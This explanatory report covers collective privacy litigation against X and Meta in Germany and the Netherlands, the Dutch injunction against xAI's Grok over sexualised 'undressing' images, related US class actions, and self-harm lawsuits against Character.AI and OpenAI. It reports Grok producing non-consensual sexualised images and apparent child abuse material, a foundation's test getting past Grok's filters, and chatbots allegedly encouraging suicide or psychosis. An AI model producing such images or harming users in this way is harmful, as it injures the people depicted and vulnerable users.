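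The Irish regulator has never declared the training lawful. In its annual report, published in June 2026, it stresses that it "has not approved or found compliant" Meta's use of the data. In May 2025 it expected Meta to report by October on how well the safeguards work. The annual report gives no date and says only that Meta's report is due once the company has completed a training run with European data.

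## Claims for money over misused data: X in Berlin and the Dutch privacy cases

noyb has yet to file the claim for €500 per user that it threatened to bring against Meta. SOMI, the Dutch foundation that applied too late to stop Meta's AI training, had already asked German courts for similar sums from TikTok and from X, formerly Twitter. In April 2026 a Berlin court dismissed the case against X without deciding whether the company had broken the law, while a similar case that SOMI brought in Amsterdam is going ahead.

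### What SOMI demanded in Germany

SOMI's lawyers, Spirit Legal, announced four lawsuits for injunctions and damages on 5 February 2025 in the press release *Class Actions Filed Against TikTok and X in Germany* (2025). The lawsuits relied on the EU's GDPR, Digital Services Act and AI Act.

The allegations about AI mainly concern the recommendation algorithms that pick each user's next video or post. According to the lawyers, TikTok feeds intimate personal data into these algorithms and adds addictive design, which endangers children's mental health. They argue that this makes TikTok one of the manipulative or exploitative AI systems that the AI Act prohibits. But the prohibition had applied for only three days when they published their press release, so it could hardly support claims about earlier years. The lawyers accuse X of using sensitive data for its recommendations without a legal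 basis and of failing to tell users about data breaches. They also hold both platforms responsible for the spread of deepfakes and disinformation.

The table multiplies the lawyers' demands by their estimates of the number of users. Its last row assumes the 6% turnout that Houthoff found in the German action over Amazon Prime.

| | TikTok | X |
|---|---|---|
| Users in Germany | 20 million | 11 million |
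| Demand per user | €500 to €2,000 | €750 to €1,000 |
| Total if every user registered | €10 billion to €40 billion | €8.3 billion to €11 billion |
| Total if 6% registered | €0.6 billion to €2.4 billion | €0.5 billion to €0.7 billion |

Even the amount in the last row would be a large sum for X. Users could register for free, according to heise online's *Users can join free collective action against X for data protection violations*. No German court appears to have ruled on the claims against TikTok yet.

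### Why the Berlin court dismissed the case against X

The Kammergericht, Berlin's higher regional court, dismissed SOMI's redress action against X on 30 April 2026, as MLex's *X sees lawsuit over GDPR breach allegations dismissed in Germany* (2026) reported. SOMI alleged that X had violated the GDPR by tracking users extensively to personalise content and advertising. It also alleged a GDPR violation over a programming error, the "API bug", which it said had let outsiders link accounts to phone numbers or email addresses. It sought at least €750 per user.

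The judges found that the users' claims did not meet the similarity requirement. According to *German Court Rejects Collective Damages Claim Under GDPR* (2026), an analysis by Gibson Dunn, a law firm that advises defendants, the problem is that the administrator only checks documents before paying and can't assess how badly each user suffered.

In the court's view, compensation for a privacy violation depends on how long users lacked control of their data, how sensitive it was, whether anyone misused it and whether the users felt fear or distress. It also depends on whether the same data had leaked before, how freely users had published it themselves and how much they had used X. For minors, age and maturity also count.

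Suppose the API bug exposed the phone numbers of a plumber who advertises his number on his van and a woman who has hidden hers from a violent former partner. A flat €750 would be a windfall for the plumber but far too little for the woman, and an administrator could not tell from a list of accounts which of them was harmed more.

SOMI suggested assessing the harm to an average user, but the judges replied that German law has no such standard for these claims. They also refused to award everyone a minimum sum that the worst affected could sue to increase, because collective actions are supposed to save the courts work. That argument is weak where the sums are small, because few people sue over a few hundred euros and a minimum payment would probably have led to few further lawsuits. The dismissal leaves every registered user to sue for the whole amount.

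### Loss of control as damage

Germany's Federal Court of Justice made such claims easier for individuals on 18 November 2024 (VI ZR 10/24). Thousands of Facebook users had sued after strangers harvested data from their profiles. The court held that losing control of personal data is itself damage, even if nobody misuses the data, and saw no objection to compensation of around €100 for that loss. Clyde & Co's *German Federal Court of Justice on GDPR mass actions* (2024) is subtitled "all clarity gone!". The court confirmed its position in November 2025 in a case about a music streaming service whose user data had appeared on the darknet, according to Clyde & Co's *GDPR damages after darknet publication* (2026).

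Under this rule, nearly everyone whose data leaks has suffered some damage. A few might not have, for instance because their phone number was already circulating after an earlier leak. Users therefore differ mainly in how much they should get, and lower courts have been setting those amounts with little evidence about the individual.

Several of these cases concern Meta's Business Tools, software through which other websites pass data about their visitors to Meta. On 3 February 2026 the Dresden Higher Regional Court held that a user can receive damages without having suffered psychologically. Users also don't have to prove that they visited websites that use the tools, according to a newsletter by IHK Saarland (2026), a chamber of commerce. *OLG Hamm* (Albrecht, 2026) reports that on 28 September the Hamm Higher Regional Court set the compensation at €750, which was also the minimum SOMI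 demanded for each X user.

These rulings make it harder to argue that nobody can assess privacy damage without a close look at each person. They don't prove the Berlin judges wrong, because they concern another company and a practice that tracks people across the web. A court that hears one user can also take that user's circumstances into account, even if it arrives at a round figure.

### The Bavarian judgment on Amazon Prime

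Eleven weeks after the Berlin dismissal, the Bavarian Supreme Court set out in detail when claims are similar enough. Its judgment of 17 July 2026, BayObLG's *Erfolglose Klage einer Verbraucherzentrale gegen Streaming-Inhalte mit neuen Werbeformaten und Qualitätseinbußen* (2026), concerns Amazon's decision to show advertisements during Prime Video films from February 2024. Amazon also withdrew its best picture and sound quality and a feature for watching together. Subscribers could avoid these changes by paying another €2.99 a month.

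Saxony's consumer centre sued Amazon to recover the €2.99 for subscribers who had paid it, arguing that Amazon had misled them about its right to change the service. It also sought at least half of the subscription fees for those who had not paid the €2.99, arguing that the service had become defective. By January 2026, 180,306 people had registered, well above the 123,000 in Houthoff's survey.

The court worked out three rules:

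- Objections that a company could raise against particular consumers, for instance that a claim is too old, do not make the claims dissimilar. The company can raise them later.
- The conditions of a claim may vary from person to person if standard documents can settle them. If a condition needs individual evidence, a redress action is normally impossible. The judges left room for an exception where the law puts the full burden of proof on the company.
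- The amount must be the same for everyone or follow from one method of calculation.

The refund claim failed this test, although every subscriber's loss was easy to calculate. German law compensates consumers for a misleading statement only if it caused their decision, and payment records don't establish why someone paid. Amazon pointed out that some subscribers might have signed up on a friend's advice without reading its email. Others might have paid even though they believed Amazon had no right to make the change.

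The claim for half the fees survived Amazon's objection that subscribers watched very different amounts and some watched nothing. But the court rejected it because, according to BEUC, the judges thought Amazon's terms did not make it clear enough that the service was free of advertising.

So claims can fail the similarity requirement even when the losses are identical, or pass when they vary, depending on what each consumer has to prove. This could help SOMI. The Bavarian judges held that courts must treat questions of proof in a redress action exactly as they would in an individual lawsuit. If Dresden's judges can award damages without evidence of distress, a court in a redress action should not need that evidence either. A list of the accounts affected by the API bug could show who lost control of their data.

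The amount of compensation would remain the obstacle. A formula could include a user's age or years on the platform, but it could hardly account for fear. SOMI could avoid the problem by claiming only for loss of control and giving up any compensation for distress. At the Federal Court's €100 per user, the total would be €1.1 billion if every German user of X took part and €66 million if 6% did.

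SOMI can also argue from EU law. The Directive on representative actions covers the GDPR, and under one of its recitals national lawmakers should not hamper the effective functioning of these actions. If privacy damages are never similar enough, German consumers can hardly use the redress action for them. But the same recital lets each member state decide how similar the claims must be, and the Bavarian court relied on this when it rejected the refund claim.

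### SOMI's appeal

SOMI announced an appeal on 1 May 2026 and said it would also consider representing users individually (MLex, *Dismissal of Berlin GDPR lawsuit against X to be appealed*, 2026). The Federal Court of Justice will hear the case on 25 February 2027 (Schebitz, *BGH prüft Abhilfeklage gegen X wegen Datenschutzverstößen*, 2026). Saxony's consumer centre has also appealed, so the court can consider the similarity requirement for both privacy and consumer contracts. The court's first civil panel will hear SOMI's appeal, whereas the sixth panel made the rulings on loss of control.

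The Federal Court of Justice hearing is unlikely to settle whether Elon Musk must pay every German X user €750, the question in the headline of MOZ's *Bundesgerichtshof entscheidet* (2026). The Berlin judges never examined whether X had violated the GDPR, so if SOMI wins, the Federal Court will probably send the case back to them.

The ruling will also matter for AI training. noyb's threatened claim against Meta would cover people who posted holiday pictures and people who wrote about an illness, all in public posts. The Berlin court counted the sensitivity of the data and its voluntary publication among the circumstances that differ from user to user. If the Federal Court agrees, German consumers could hardly use a redress action to claim non-material damages over AI training. Gibson Dunn expects defendants in Germany to argue early on that the claims are not similar enough, much as American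 defendants concentrate on defeating certification.

Individual lawsuits would then be the main route to compensation. Freshfields reports that litigation funders have begun acquiring claims in Germany, though legal insurers remain cautious about paying for GDPR lawsuits. Volkswagen faced tens of thousands of individual lawsuits, but its customers stood to recover far more than €750 each. If 1% of X's German users each sued for €750, the courts would have to handle 110,000 lawsuits and X would risk €82.5 million plus legal costs.

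### The Dutch case against X

SOMI had sued X in Amsterdam on 16 August 2024, almost six months before its lawyers announced the German lawsuits. It represents all Dutch users of X who don't opt out. On 27 May 2026, four weeks after the Berlin dismissal, the Amsterdam District Court found that SOMI met most of the conditions for bringing the case. The court asked for more evidence that SOMI could afford the lawsuit and that its funders did not control it. X had disputed both points. In October the court was satisfied, according to SOMI (2026), and it can now consider whether X broke the law.

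The court defined three groups of Dutch residents. One is people whose data was in the datasets that leaked from X. Another is people whom X targeted with unauthorised personalised advertising after 25 August 2023. The largest includes everyone who has used X since that date, and its claims concern X's duty under the Digital Services Act to limit risks such as hate speech.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already taken a more generous view of privacy damages. On 7 October 2025, it held that people can claim non-material damages under the GDPR collectively, Gibson Dunn notes. It has also confirmed SOMI's standing in a case over TikTok's use of data, according to MLex's *TikTok privacy case advances as Dutch court backs SOMI foundation*.

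Part of the explanation is that Dutch procedure allows for differences between group members. Under the Dutch code of civil procedure, a court can set damages by category, so it could put the plumber and the woman in hiding in different categories if the records distinguished them. In July 2026 the Amsterdam District Court admitted a claim against the banks ING and bunq for about 700 victims of an alleged gold investment fraud. BEUC reports that the court found the claims similar enough even though the victims had lost different amounts.

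The Amsterdam court has decided only that SOMI may bring its case. It has not yet decided whether users suffered damage that X must pay for. Neither its ruling nor the Berlin ruling requires X to pay anyone or change anything.

### Oracle, Salesforce and proof of support

Dutch law requires a foundation to be representative of the group it sues for, to prevent it from suing for millions of people who have never heard of it. The Dutch Supreme Court explained how a foundation can meet this requirement in a case about online tracking.

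The Privacy Collective, a Dutch foundation, accuses the software companies Oracle and Salesforce of using cookies to build profiles of about ten million internet users for purposes such as advertising. It claims at least €500 per person, or €5 billion from each company, according to Houthoff's *Supreme Court rules on jurisdiction, representativeness and similarity*. To show support for the case, the foundation cited clicks on a "like" button on its website. The Amsterdam District Court found this insufficient and refused to hear the claim. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision because it found the clicks sufficient when combined with the backing of civil society organisations.

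On 17 July 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the Court of Appeal's standard was too low. A foundation must show that a sufficiently large part of the group supports it, and it can use anonymous clicks as evidence only if it can link them to individual people.

The ruling brings the Dutch system slightly closer to opt-in. Foundations will have to collect names, which will be harder in a case about something as obscure as advertising cookies than in one against a well-known app. But the requirement affects only whether a foundation may sue, and once it has enough support, its claim still covers everyone in the group.

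### Sixteen Dutch cases and €80 billion

The article *€80 Billion in claims, but no damage?* (2026) reviews all 16 collective GDPR actions brought under the WAMCA from 2020, when the law took effect, to July 2026. The claims are estimated at more than €80 billion in total. According to BEUC, the article's main lesson is that compensable damage is difficult to prove for a whole group, particularly when the claim rests on loss of control, an infringement of privacy or fear of future misuse.

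The study covers every case instead of a sample, so it reliably shows where Dutch privacy claims run into difficulty. Its total, like CMS's €36 billion for Dutch opt-out claims, is a much less reliable guide to what companies might have to pay.

Even after admitting a claim and finding that X violated the GDPR, a Dutch judge will still have to decide whether users suffered damage and how much each category of user should receive. The Berlin judges considered these questions before looking at the company's conduct. Under the Dutch approach, the company has to defend its conduct first, and it may choose to settle at that stage. Claimants can wait a long time for this advantage, because Dutch courts took an average of 554 days to decide whether a collective action was admissible.

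### The American test of concrete harm

American claimants also have to show harm before a federal court will hear them, and the Supreme Court made this harder in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). The credit agency TransUnion had marked the files of people whose names resembled those on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. A car dealer saw the alert on Sergio Ramirez's credit report and refused to sell him a car. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts, and a jury awarded each of them more than $7,000.

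The Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that most of them should not have received anything. TransUnion had sent misleading reports on 1,853 people to businesses, and those people could claim damages for its carelessness. The other 6,332 could not, because the alerts had stayed in the company's files. The majority held that, beyond a violation of a statute, claimants need a concrete harm that closely resembles one American courts have traditionally recognised, such as damage to reputation or intrusion into private life. A risk of future harm does not in itself justify damages.

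German law is more generous than American law on this point. An X user whose phone number was exposed but never looked up could probably not claim damages in an American federal court, but a German user who had lost control of the number could claim them under the rulings of Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

Once American claimants have shown concrete harm, they have an advantage over German ones, because a class action can go ahead even if its members are owed different amounts. Judges can leave individual damages for a later phase, which the German redress action does not have. Gibson Dunn concludes that the German similarity requirement may be stricter than the American test for certification.

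### How American juries put a price on privacy

In 2025, privacy claims before two federal juries in San Francisco got past the point at which the Berlin case stopped. In *Rodriguez v. Google*, users had switched off a setting, which was supposed to stop Google from saving their activity in apps, but Google kept collecting data through its software in those apps. In September the jury found that this had invaded their privacy and awarded $425.7 million to about 98 million people.

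That is about $4.34 per person. The users must have differed widely in what their apps revealed about them, and some may have barely noticed the setting. The jury awarded compensation for the whole class without examining each member's feelings, which comes close to relying on an average user, as the Berlin judges refused to do. The users' lawyers had asked for more than $31 billion, over 70 times the award. Google said it would appeal.

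The claimants in *Frasco v. Flo Health* were women who had entered details of their periods and pregnancies in an app called Flo. Meta's software inside the app sent information about them to Meta. In August 2025 the jury found that Meta had violated California's law against secret recording. Like the Illinois law on face scans, that law provides for statutory damages, in this case $5,000 per violation. Damages for a million women with one violation each would be $5 billion, although a judge could reduce that sum. The women also sued Google and Flo Health, which agreed to settle for $48 million and $8 million.

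Damages were easier to calculate in a third case. In July 2025 a state court jury in San Jose ordered Google to pay $314.6 million to about 14 million Californians because their idle Android phones had used mobile data to send information to the company. Mobile data has a market price, so the jury could base its award of about $22 per person on that. Control over a phone number has no market price, so similar claims in Europe depend heavily on what the judges consider fair.

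A fixed sum per violation would solve most of SOMI's problem in Germany. The administrator would only have to check that X had violated a registered user's rights and pay the amount set by law. But judges could not introduce such a rule, because the GDPR entitles people to compensation for damage they have suffered, and the European Court of Justice has held that this compensation must not serve as a punishment. EU lawmakers would have to amend the GDPR.

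## Grok's undressing images: a Dutch foundation and US class actions against xAI

SOMI's case against X in Amsterdam has lasted more than two years, and the court has not yet examined what X did. In early 2026, another Dutch foundation, Offlimits, won an order from the same court only seven weeks after a warning letter. Offlimits wanted to stop Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, from undressing people in photographs, and it asked for no money. The order binds both X and xAI. In California, people whose pictures Grok altered are suing xAI for damages over the same feature, and their cases are still at an early stage.

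### What Grok did with other people's photographs

According to the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), Musk announced around 29 December 2025 that X users could have Grok edit pictures posted on the platform. A user could tag Grok's account in a reply with an instruction, and Grok would publicly post the altered picture. Many users told it to remove a woman's clothes or put her in a bikini. Grok did not ask the people in the pictures for consent or notify them.

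The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit organisation, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Its researchers examined 20,000 of about 4.6 million images, classed 65% as sexualised and judged that 101 probably showed minors, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. The figure for children is less certain because it is based on only those 101 images, so chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low. The estimate also doesn't show how many of the images depicted real people who had not agreed. The first class action put the total at more than 4.4 million images in nine days, 41% to 65% of them sexualised, which would be between 1.8 and 2.9 million (ABA Journal, 2026).

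xAI says it added filters against sexualised images of minors on 4 January. On 9 January it limited image generation to paying users, which made abuse harder to commit anonymously but also turned the feature into something to sell. The European Commission commented that child sexual abuse material "is not a premium privilege". On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures to show real people in revealing clothing. Two days later the Guardian reported that its journalists could still use Grok to make videos of real women stripping to bikinis, and post them on X. xAI told the Dutch court that stricter safeguards had been in place worldwide since 20 January.

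### A ban without a claim for damages

Offlimits runs the Dutch hotline for reports of child sexual abuse material and a helpline for victims of online abuse. On 4 February it wrote to xAI and X, asking them to promise to stop, and to pay €100,000 for each day they broke that promise. Offlimits' *Summons in Summary Proceedings* (2026) reports that a lawyer who usually acts for X in the Netherlands replied that he would not act in this case, and that X wanted such letters by post. The companies themselves did not respond until 6 March, ten days after Offlimits served the summons.

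The case falls under the WAMCA, but Offlimits avoided most of that law's requirements by claiming no damages. The judge accepted that a foundation acting in the public interest doesn't have to name its supporters or prove that it has enough of them. The foundation suing Oracle and Salesforce over online tracking has struggled with this requirement. Offlimits also chose urgent proceedings because its earlier full lawsuit against a pornography site had taken more than two years, although that suit also sought only an injunction.

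xAI and X told the court that they also opposed such images, which left the judge to decide whether their safeguards worked. In their letter of 6 March the companies categorically rejected any suggestion that Grok still allowed them. The two sides met on 9 March, and the companies' lawyers then asked Offlimits which accounts and prompts had got past the safeguards. That same day, Offlimits used Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a sexualised video. Grok did not check whether he had consented. Offlimits sent the companies its examples on 11 March, a day before the hearing.

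The judge found the companies' defence inconsistent. They said Grok could not produce abuse images of children, but also that nobody could fully guarantee this. Their list of safeguards covered Grok on X and on its website but apparently not the separate app. They had repeated Offlimits' prompts and reported that Grok on X refused them, but they had never tested prompts that mentioned a minor's age, because such tests are illegal. This is a real difficulty for any developer, but a developer that can't run these tests has little basis for a categorical denial.

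xAI also argued that the users make the images and that Grok is only their tool. The judge replied that a court can order a company to prevent unlawful images whether or not the company is liable for them. Since xAI controls what Grok can do, it is the right party to stop them. This spared the court the question of who creates the images, which is central to the American cases.

The judge relied on the GDPR for pictures of real people, because Grok processes the faces of people who have not consented. Abuse images of invented children may involve no personal data, so the ban on those rests on Dutch tort law. Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, sees in the judgment the logic of the European Court of Justice's *Russmedia* ruling of December 2025, which requires platforms to check consent before they publish sensitive data about someone.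 Offlimits had relied heavily on that ruling, but the judgment never cites it. The judge used the companies' privacy policies to determine who is responsible for Dutch users' data.

In Amsterdam, reasonable doubt about xAI's safeguards was enough for an order, and Offlimits could raise that doubt with a single test. Uncertainty therefore counted against xAI, whereas uncertainty about how AI models handle personal data had helped Meta in Cologne.

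### How far the order reaches

The order of 26 March 2026 took effect immediately, and it treats the three companies differently:

- **xAI** must not let Grok undress people who live in the Netherlands without their express consent. It must also not produce or spread child sexual abuse material there.
- **X's Irish company**, which runs the platform in Europe, must not offer Grok on X while xAI is breaking either ban.
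- **X Corp.**, the American company, must not offer Grok on X while xAI is breaking the ban on undressing Dutch residents.

The order against X Corp. is narrower because a Dutch court has no jurisdiction over pictures of invented people that circulate abroad. But the judge held that a Dutch resident shown in a picture suffers harm in the Netherlands even if X Corp. spreads it elsewhere. Each company risks a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, if it violates the order.

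The day after the ruling, Offlimits (2026) announced that xAI could no longer offer the feature anywhere in the world because Grok does not check where victims live. The foundation argues that xAI can't distinguish Dutch people from everyone else, according to *X's Grok ordered to halt non-consensual 'nudified' images involving Dutch residents* (Brandstätter, 2026). However, the court's summary in the Dutch original of the ruling, *Vonnis in kort geding* (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2026), limits the ban to people who live in the Netherlands and to images made or spread there.

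Both descriptions are defensible. A user in Ohio can upload a photograph of a woman from Utrecht, and Grok cannot determine where she lives. xAI can therefore reliably protect her only by refusing such requests for everyone or requiring proof of consent each time. But the order does not protect a woman from Ohio, and xAI would owe no penalty under it if Grok undressed her in an image. Offlimits therefore goes too far when it says that the ruling itself applies worldwide.

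The penalties are small for companies of this size. Each reaches its €10 million limit after 100 days, and Offlimits would then have to go back to court. According to the summons, xAI raised $20 billion around the time of the scandal, and €10 million is about 0.06% of that. X, unlike Clearview, has a company in Dublin, and EU law allows a Dutch judgment to be enforced against that company's assets. But collecting from xAI in the United States could be as hard as collecting Clearview's European fines.

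xAI also had to explain to Offlimits in writing how it was complying. No such explanation has become public, and neither has an appeal or a penalty payment. The only sum the order certainly cost the companies is €2,226.57 in legal costs.

There is little later evidence of compliance. In a July NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026), journalists asked several chatbots to put a woman in a bikini. Google's and OpenAI's chatbots refused, while a free version of Grok showed an error when loading images. The error doesn't establish that Grok would have refused, and one prompt on a free account shows little about the paid versions. The same month, British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court in London to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026).

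### The American class actions

The first class action began on 23 January 2026, 12 days before Offlimits' letter. A woman from South Carolina had posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, and found the next day that Grok had published a version showing her in a revealing bikini. The altered image stayed up for three days, and she missed work while trying to have it removed. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) reports that she wants to represent everyone in the United States whom Grok depicted in a sexualised image without consent.

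Her lawyers argue that Grok is a dangerous product, alleging defective design, negligence and public nuisance. They also bring claims over the images' effects on the people in them, including defamation, intrusion into private life and use of a person's likeness. In the complaint, they accuse xAI of not filtering sexual and abusive material out of its training data, and say that Google and OpenAI do filter theirs.

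Three teenagers from Tennessee filed the second class action on 16 March, ten days before the Dutch order. They want to represent thousands of people who were shown as minors in such images. Their link to xAI is less direct, because the perpetrator used neither Grok nor X. According to the Nashville radio station WPLN, they allege that he used an app that ran on xAI's model. If they succeed, a developer could be liable for what other companies build on its models. In July, their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser added two more victims, whose family photographs had allegedly been processed by the Grok app itself. They also added Stability AI as a defendant, alleging that it had trained its freely downloadable models on abuse material and that "nudify" apps were then built on those models.

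Neither complaint has led to a certified class. Whether Grok lacked reasonable safeguards has the same answer for every member, which favours certification. But someone has to find the members, many of whom may not know that an image of them exists, and a court would have to establish who had consented. Distress also varies from person to person, as the Berlin judges emphasised in SOMI's case against X. A class seeking only an injunction would avoid many of these problems, because Rule 23 then doesn't require common questions to predominate over individual ones.

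The possible US damages are far larger than the Dutch penalties. The women invoke California's publicity statute, which sets minimum damages of $750 for each person whose likeness a company knowingly uses to sell its products. If a hypothetical 100,000 people qualified, the minimum would total $75 million. Victims of federal child pornography offences can choose to receive $150,000 each instead of proving their losses. If the teenagers could bring their claims under that law for a hypothetical 2,000 people, xAI would face $300 million, almost nine times the maximum Dutch penalties for all three companies combined.

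So far, xAI has mostly contested where the plaintiffs may sue. Since November 2024, X's terms of use have required users to sue in courts in northern Texas, and xAI asked the judge in San José to transfer the January case there or pause it during related criminal proceedings. By then there were four plaintiffs, one of them a man. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) reports that xAI relied on the fact that three of them had clicked "Got it" on a notice about new terms. The fourth was apparently never an X user. On 30 July the judge let the plaintiffs keep their names secret, and in late September he refused to transfer or pause the case, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

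Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI on her own in New York in January over sexualised images of herself, with less success. Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026) reports that the judge denied her request for an urgent order but told xAI to explain why he should not grant one later. In July he refused to halt the transfer of her case to Texas, where xAI has sued her for breaking its terms of service by suing in New York.

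Offlimits avoided this dispute over where to sue, partly because it was not suing as a user of X and had not accepted terms that require users to sue in Texas. The Dutch judge ruled on jurisdiction, standing and the ban in one judgment, while the Californian judge took eight months to decide only that the women's case would stay in California.

### Whether legal immunity covers images a company's own model makes

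Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability for content that someone else provides. If a user posts a fake nude picture made elsewhere, X can usually rely on this protection. A service loses it if it helped to create the content, which courts in California take to mean contributing materially to what makes the content unlawful.

xAI could argue that the user supplies both the photograph and the wish to see the person naked, and that Grok only carries out the instruction, much as photo-editing software would. But ordinary editing software leaves the user to draw the missing body, whereas Grok generates it. Since the unlawful part of the picture comes from xAI's model, the plaintiffs have the better argument. In Axios' *Grok's explicit images reveal AI's legal ambiguities* (2026) the law professor Ari Waldman says that immunity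 would cover an image a third party had created, but does not apply automatically when people create it with the company's own AI tools.

The ruling closest to the Grok cases came in March 2026, when a federal judge in California considered whether Meta had helped to create fraudulent adverts for shares by offering scammers AI tools to improve them. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, reads the decision as a fairly easy defeat for Meta. Atkins (2026), in *AI Tools May 'Disrobe' Meta Of Section 230 Shield, Judge Says*, reports more cautiously that the judge found a factual dispute about what the tools had contributed. Atkins's reading is safer, but even a factual dispute would let a case go forward, and Grok contributes much more to its images than a tool that improves an existing advert.

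A company that loses this argument also has to wait before it can appeal. On 10 August the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's immediate appeals against decisions denying it immunity in other cases (Nguyen (2026), in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). If the trial judge denies xAI immunity, xAI will probably have to defend the case through certification and perhaps a trial before a higher court considers the question, which would make a settlement more attractive. No ruling on Section 230 in the Grok class actions has become public.

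### What moved the company

The table lists product changes, lawsuits and official action in chronological order. The entries for the safeguards of 4 and 20 January follow xAI's account to the Dutch court.

| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | Grok begins editing pictures on X | Product |
| 4 January 2026 | Filters against sexualised images of minors | Product |
| 5 January | European Commission calls the images illegal | Official |
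| 9 January | Image generation for paying users only | Product |
| 14 January | X announces a block on undressing real people | Product |
| By 15 January | St. Clair sues in New York | Lawsuit |
| 20 January | Stricter safeguards worldwide | Product |
| 23 January | First class action | Lawsuit |
| 23 January | Attorneys general of 35 jurisdictions write to xAI | Official |
| 26 January | Commission opens an investigation under the Digital Services Act | Official |
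| 4 February | Offlimits' letter | Lawsuit |
| February | Irish data protection regulator opens an investigation | Official |
| 24 February | Offlimits' summons | Lawsuit |
| 16 March | Teenagers' class action | Lawsuit |
| 25 March | City of Baltimore sues | Lawsuit |
| 26 March | Amsterdam order | Lawsuit |
| July | xAI sues a user over abuse images | Lawsuit |
| Late September | Women's class action stays in California | Lawsuit |
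| Early December | EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect | Official |

Every known restriction came before the first class action and before Offlimits' letter. Only the last restriction came late enough for St. Clair's suit to have influenced it. The Dutch judge attributed the January measures to the public outcry, and the dates support that. Pressure from governments probably mattered too. The Commission had condemned the images by 5 January, and countries including Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily banned xAI's tools. Bad press alone may have worried the company less, because, according to Offlimits, more people than ever were using X in early January and Grok's app had entered the top ten for downloads. The company may also have expected lawsuits before anyone filed one, but nothing on the public record shows this.

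By contrast, the summons from Offlimits forced the companies to describe their safeguards after a month of silence, and the foundation's test showed that those safeguards did not work reliably. The order then set a penalty for breaking a promise that X and xAI had made voluntarily and could otherwise have dropped once attention faded. No changes to Grok since the order have been made public, so its effect on the product is unknown.

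The American lawsuits have not led to any known change. xAI has responded to legal pressure mostly by trying to shift responsibility to others. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July the company sued a South Carolina man who had allegedly used Grok to generate abuse images, the first time it had sued a user. That same summer, xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against nudify apps. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) criticises the law as too broad, but reports that the judge asked why xAI had waited three months if the matter was so urgent.

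The prospect of lawsuits or fines did not make xAI careful before the launch either. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The Digital Services Act requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, but none of X's three reports mentions Grok. As of 3 December 2026, more than ten months after opening its investigation, the Commission had not reached a decision.

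## Chatbots and self-harm: injury lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI

American families who blame a chatbot for a suicide sue only for themselves, unlike the people suing xAI over Grok's images, who want to represent everyone the chatbot depicted in the same way. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court records on an app company's website, reports that no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by 25 October 2026. But Character.AI has settled with several families and filed for bankruptcy, and OpenAI faces at least 19 private injury suits. Both companies have changed how their chatbots treat teenagers.

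### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In the Character.AI app, users talk with chatbots that play fictional characters or companions. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking with these chatbots. On 22 October 2024 she sued Character Technologies, the company behind the app, in a federal court in Florida. She also sued its two founders and Google, which had rehired them that year in a deal that brought Character.AI $2.7 billion, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

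Two Texas parents sued in December 2024, and Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025) reported three more complaints filed within two days in September 2025. On 7 January 2026, Garcia and the defendants told the court they had agreed to settle. Moen writes that most of the families' agreements were part of one "global settlement". A referee approved the individual settlements on 11 October, and Garcia withdrew her suit for good four days later. The court file does not include the terms.

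Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It had also struggled to earn money, so the lawsuits were probably only part of the cause. News Radio 96.7's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026) reports that Disney is to buy some of the company's assets for $20 million. Investors valued the whole company at $1 billion in 2023.

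A bankruptcy filing generally halts lawsuits for money, and anyone with a new claim has to share what is left with the other creditors. That is why Garcia's lawyers also sued Google. Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app, and that investing in a company and selling it services did not make it responsible for a death. The judge let the claims against Google go ahead, and Google joined the settlement.

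### Raine v. OpenAI and the suits that followed

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, after the death of their 16-year-old son Adam. Seven more suits followed on 6 November. By the end of that month, the *Tort case tracker* on the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World listed 13 product liability suits over chatbots, eight of them against OpenAI.

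In February 2026 a California judge grouped twelve suits against OpenAI. Others have arrived since:

- The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, is suing in federal court. In April the judge refused to dismiss or pause the case, reasoning that the state proceedings would not resolve all its claims, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports.
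- A Canadian mother sued in June over her daughter's suicide.
- The parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy blame ChatGPT for a plan to reduce her medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.
- Four more people or families sued in San Francisco on 14 October. One of the four suits concerns a 15-year-old boy who died by suicide. In two others, adults allege that months of conversation with ChatGPT drove them into psychosis (Tech Justice Law (2026)).

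The Raines' case has not gone to trial, and no trial date is public. The Raines opposed grouping their case with eleven newer ones. The grouping paused all twelve cases until the court system appointed one judge to handle them.

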